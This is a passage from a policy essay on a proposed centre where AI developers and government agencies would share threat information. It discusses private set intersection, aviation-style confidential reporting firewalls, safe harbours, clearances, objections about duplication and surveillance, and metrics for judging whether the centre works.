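A technique called private set intersection could let the three organisations learn that they have one address in common without showing one another the rest of their lists. Each organisation scrambles the addresses on its own list with a secret key, then passes the scrambled list to the others, who scramble it again with their keys. The order of the scrambling doesn't affect the result, so an address on all three lists ends up as the same string of characters each time, while the other addresses stay unreadable.

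The first comparison could reveal only the number of matches, so no names would leave the company at that stage. A single match would give the FBI a specific reason to seek the customer's details through a subpoena or other legal process. If there were 300 matches, the search was probably too broad.

The technique would leave legal questions open. The developers would be searching their records at an agency's request, which is the situation that worries courts, and even a count might reveal something about a customer. Congress could write a narrow rule for such comparisons, with a judge approving the lists in advance, but the agency would have to explain to that judge why it was interested in pump controllers and contractors. The technique also works only if someone has already guessed which lists to compare, and it would miss the man if he had used two email addresses.

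Comparing names in this way would be worth testing on a small scale with invented data. Until somebody shows that it works and a court or Congress accepts it, a centre that handles patterns without names is the safer choice. Such a centre would improve developers' safeguards but catch few individual spies.

### Keeping reports away from police and regulators

Hersman wants clear firewalls to stop regulators and law enforcement from using shared data for punitive action, so that developers stay willing to admit weaknesses. Her centre would also stay separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic policing.

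American aviation has done something similar for 50 years. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 aboard. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over receiving the reports in 1976.

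NASA's analysts can call a pilot to ask questions before they remove the names. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish pilots. It also waives the usual penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send about 100,000 reports in a busy year, which suggests that many of them trust it.

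In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA wasn't getting the full benefit of a related scheme, in which its inspectors review reports together with airlines and unions. Confidentiality had persuaded people to report, but it didn't ensure that anyone learned from the reports, because the FAA had no good way to analyse them nationally. The FAA's unclear rules also risked turning the scheme into an amnesty.

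NASA's method would suit findings about jailbreaks and dangerous abilities, since other developers need to know how a safeguard failed more than whose it was. It would give AI companies less anonymity than it gives pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only five to ten leading developers, and an expert could often guess the company from its model's behavior. The method also wouldn't suit a report about a spy, since removing names would defeat the report's purpose.

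A firewall for AI reports should therefore protect the company that sends the report, not the suspect it describes. If a developer tells the centre that a customer is planning to poison a water supply, the FBI has to be able to act. A regulator shouldn't be able to fine the developer based on that message, though it could still investigate independently. The Frontier Model Forum already limits its members to using shared information for listed safety and security purposes. It also warns that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a formal duty to report. That risk has grown since the White House ordered companies to report incidents immediately, because a frank conversation about an old problem could now reveal that a company reported it late.

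The safe harbour should have a similar limit. OpenAI asks for legal certainty when developers share threat intelligence, but says the law shouldn't give companies "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm. British Columbia should still be able to sue OpenAI over what it did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The protection should cover sending a warning, so a company is no worse off than if it had stayed silent.

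Officials could promise all this in a policy document, but another official could withdraw the promise. In the hypothetical calculation of a company's incentives, the company shared information only when it thought the chance of a penalty was below 0.4%. After the disputes of 2026, few executives would be that confident of avoiding a penalty without a law to protect them. Hersman accepts that relief from export controls may also require legislation, so the most valuable protections are likely to come last.

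### Who gets cleared

Hersman's small core of cleared experts could read the original intelligence, work out what it meant for a model and write a version for uncleared engineers. She suggests that companies and agencies share staff and costs, partly because government salaries are much lower. A liaison officer who has spent six months at a developer would know which details its investigators can search for.

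The reserve corps would solve a different problem, the wait for a security clearance, which is typically more than six months for people in industry. Under Rosen and Covino's plan, the government would vet experts before a crisis and appoint them as temporary employees when it needed them. A new council could call on them if an incident became severe enough.

LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance routes are too slow to bring in outside AI experts in a crisis. One of the more promising routes, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost. It covers universities, nonprofits and similar bodies, but not ordinary companies such as OpenAI. Special government employees can come from companies, but may serve at most 130 days in a year.

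A reservist could also face a conflict of interest. An OpenAI engineer might be the best person to judge a flaw in Anthropic's model, but Anthropic would reasonably object to showing her the flaw. The centre could call on academics or former employees instead, though they may know less about the newest models.

Neither plan would get a security clearance for the foreign engineer who maintains the classifier. He would still need someone to write him a useful tear line, and a permanent staff could do that far more often than a reserve that meets only in emergencies.

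### Three objections

The first objection is that another organisation would duplicate existing efforts and give companies another set of meetings, forms and contacts. On the day Hersman published her proposal, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the government would bring AI developers and essential services together to share information about software flaws, a description that fits Gold Eagle. The RAND researchers add that industry has made little use of many federal sharing platforms.

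Hersman replies that her centre would fill gaps and leave existing work alone. This is convincing for classified biological intelligence, which has no regular channel, but much less so for software flaws. The centre should start by listing in writing the kinds of reports it won't accept, and should send any it receives to the organisation that already handles them. If that list is hard to write, the critics are probably right that the centre would overlap with existing work.

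A centre could also help the largest companies at the expense of everyone else. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that the way people now talk about AI risk could have long-term effects on who controls the technology. Large developers can afford secure rooms, cleared staff and lawyers. If they also help govern the centre, they could shape its rules and learn about threats months before a start-up does.

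Banking offers some support for this worry. In 2016 eight of the largest American banks formed a smaller group alongside the financial sector's ISAC to work more closely with the government on risks to the whole financial system. This was reasonable, since the failure of one of them could hurt the others. A small group can also build trust more easily than thousands of members. But the arrangement gave the biggest firms a closer relationship with the agencies than most banks could get.

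An AI centre could reduce large companies' advantage by publishing its membership criteria, paying for some smaller companies' clearances and sending an unclassified version of each warning to every developer that needs it. These measures would not make a start-up equal to Google, but whether a company is warned of an attempted theft would no longer depend on its size. The Frontier Model Forum says it is working to include other frontier companies.

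The most serious objection is that the centre could become a way for intelligence agencies to watch ordinary users. To prevent this, Hersman would exclude identifiable logs, keep the centre away from intelligence collection and policing, and copy the legal oversight of the National Counterterrorism Center. But in 2012 the attorney general loosened the National Counterterrorism Center's limits on keeping information about Americans. Until then, it generally had 180 days to find and discard any that had no link to terrorism. The new guidelines let it keep whole government databases for up to five years while it searched them.

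The Christmas Day plot gave officials a reason for the change by showing that an apparently harmless record can become important later. The same argument would apply to almost any chatbot conversation. The law that creates the centre should therefore limit what information it may receive and how long it may keep that information. An independent inspector should be able to check the centre's computers as well as its policies. If Congress won't agree to those conditions, the centre should handle only findings about models.

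### How to tell whether it works

GAO found in 2023 that the government's plan to implement its national cybersecurity strategy lacked measures of what information sharing achieved. An AI centre should choose its measures before it opens, so that nobody can choose them to hide bad results.

| Measure | What to count | How the centre could make it look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to use | Days from the moment a reviewer confirms a threat until a recipient acts on it | Start counting when the centre receives the report |
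| Share of reports acted on | Reports that lead to a new safeguard, a closed account or an investigation | Accept only easy cases |
| Feedback returned | Reports whose sender learns within 30 days whether they helped | Send everyone the same letter |
| Errors about innocent users | People reported who turn out to have done nothing wrong | Never check |

The centre should publish the typical time and the time for the slowest tenth of reports, because an average can hide one disastrous delay. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws CAISI found, while developers waited 138 days from the White House's promise of intelligence on distillation to the agencies' public advisory. A single target between those two would mean little, because technical flaws may need a limit of hours, while assessments of a foreign weapons programme can reasonably take weeks.

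A high share of useful reports can also be a bad sign. If the centre passes on only what it is certain of, recipients will act on nearly every report, but the centre will miss the cases it exists to find. After any serious attack, an inspector should check the records of everyone involved for pieces of information that nobody put together. The Senate committee did this after the Christmas Day plot and found 14 failures, from which the government learned more than it could have from a count of successful warnings.

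An agency could give feedback without revealing secrets by telling a developer that a report was new and useful, confirmed something already known, or was wrong. Even learning that a report was wrong would help the developer's reviewers adjust their judgement. If an agency can't give any of these answers, the centre should record that too, since a company that never gets an answer may eventually stop sending reports.

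Errors about innocent users are the hardest to count because analysts usually drop a weak case without proving that the person was blameless. An inspector could instead investigate a random sample of reports. In the earlier invented example, about 58% of the people reported had done nothing wrong. A sample of 200 reports would measure that figure to within about seven percentage points, easily enough to distinguish it from the 92% that the looser rule produced. The inspector should also check what happened to the innocent people. When an agency clears someone, it should delete the file and tell the developer, who can then reopen the account if it was closed by mistake.
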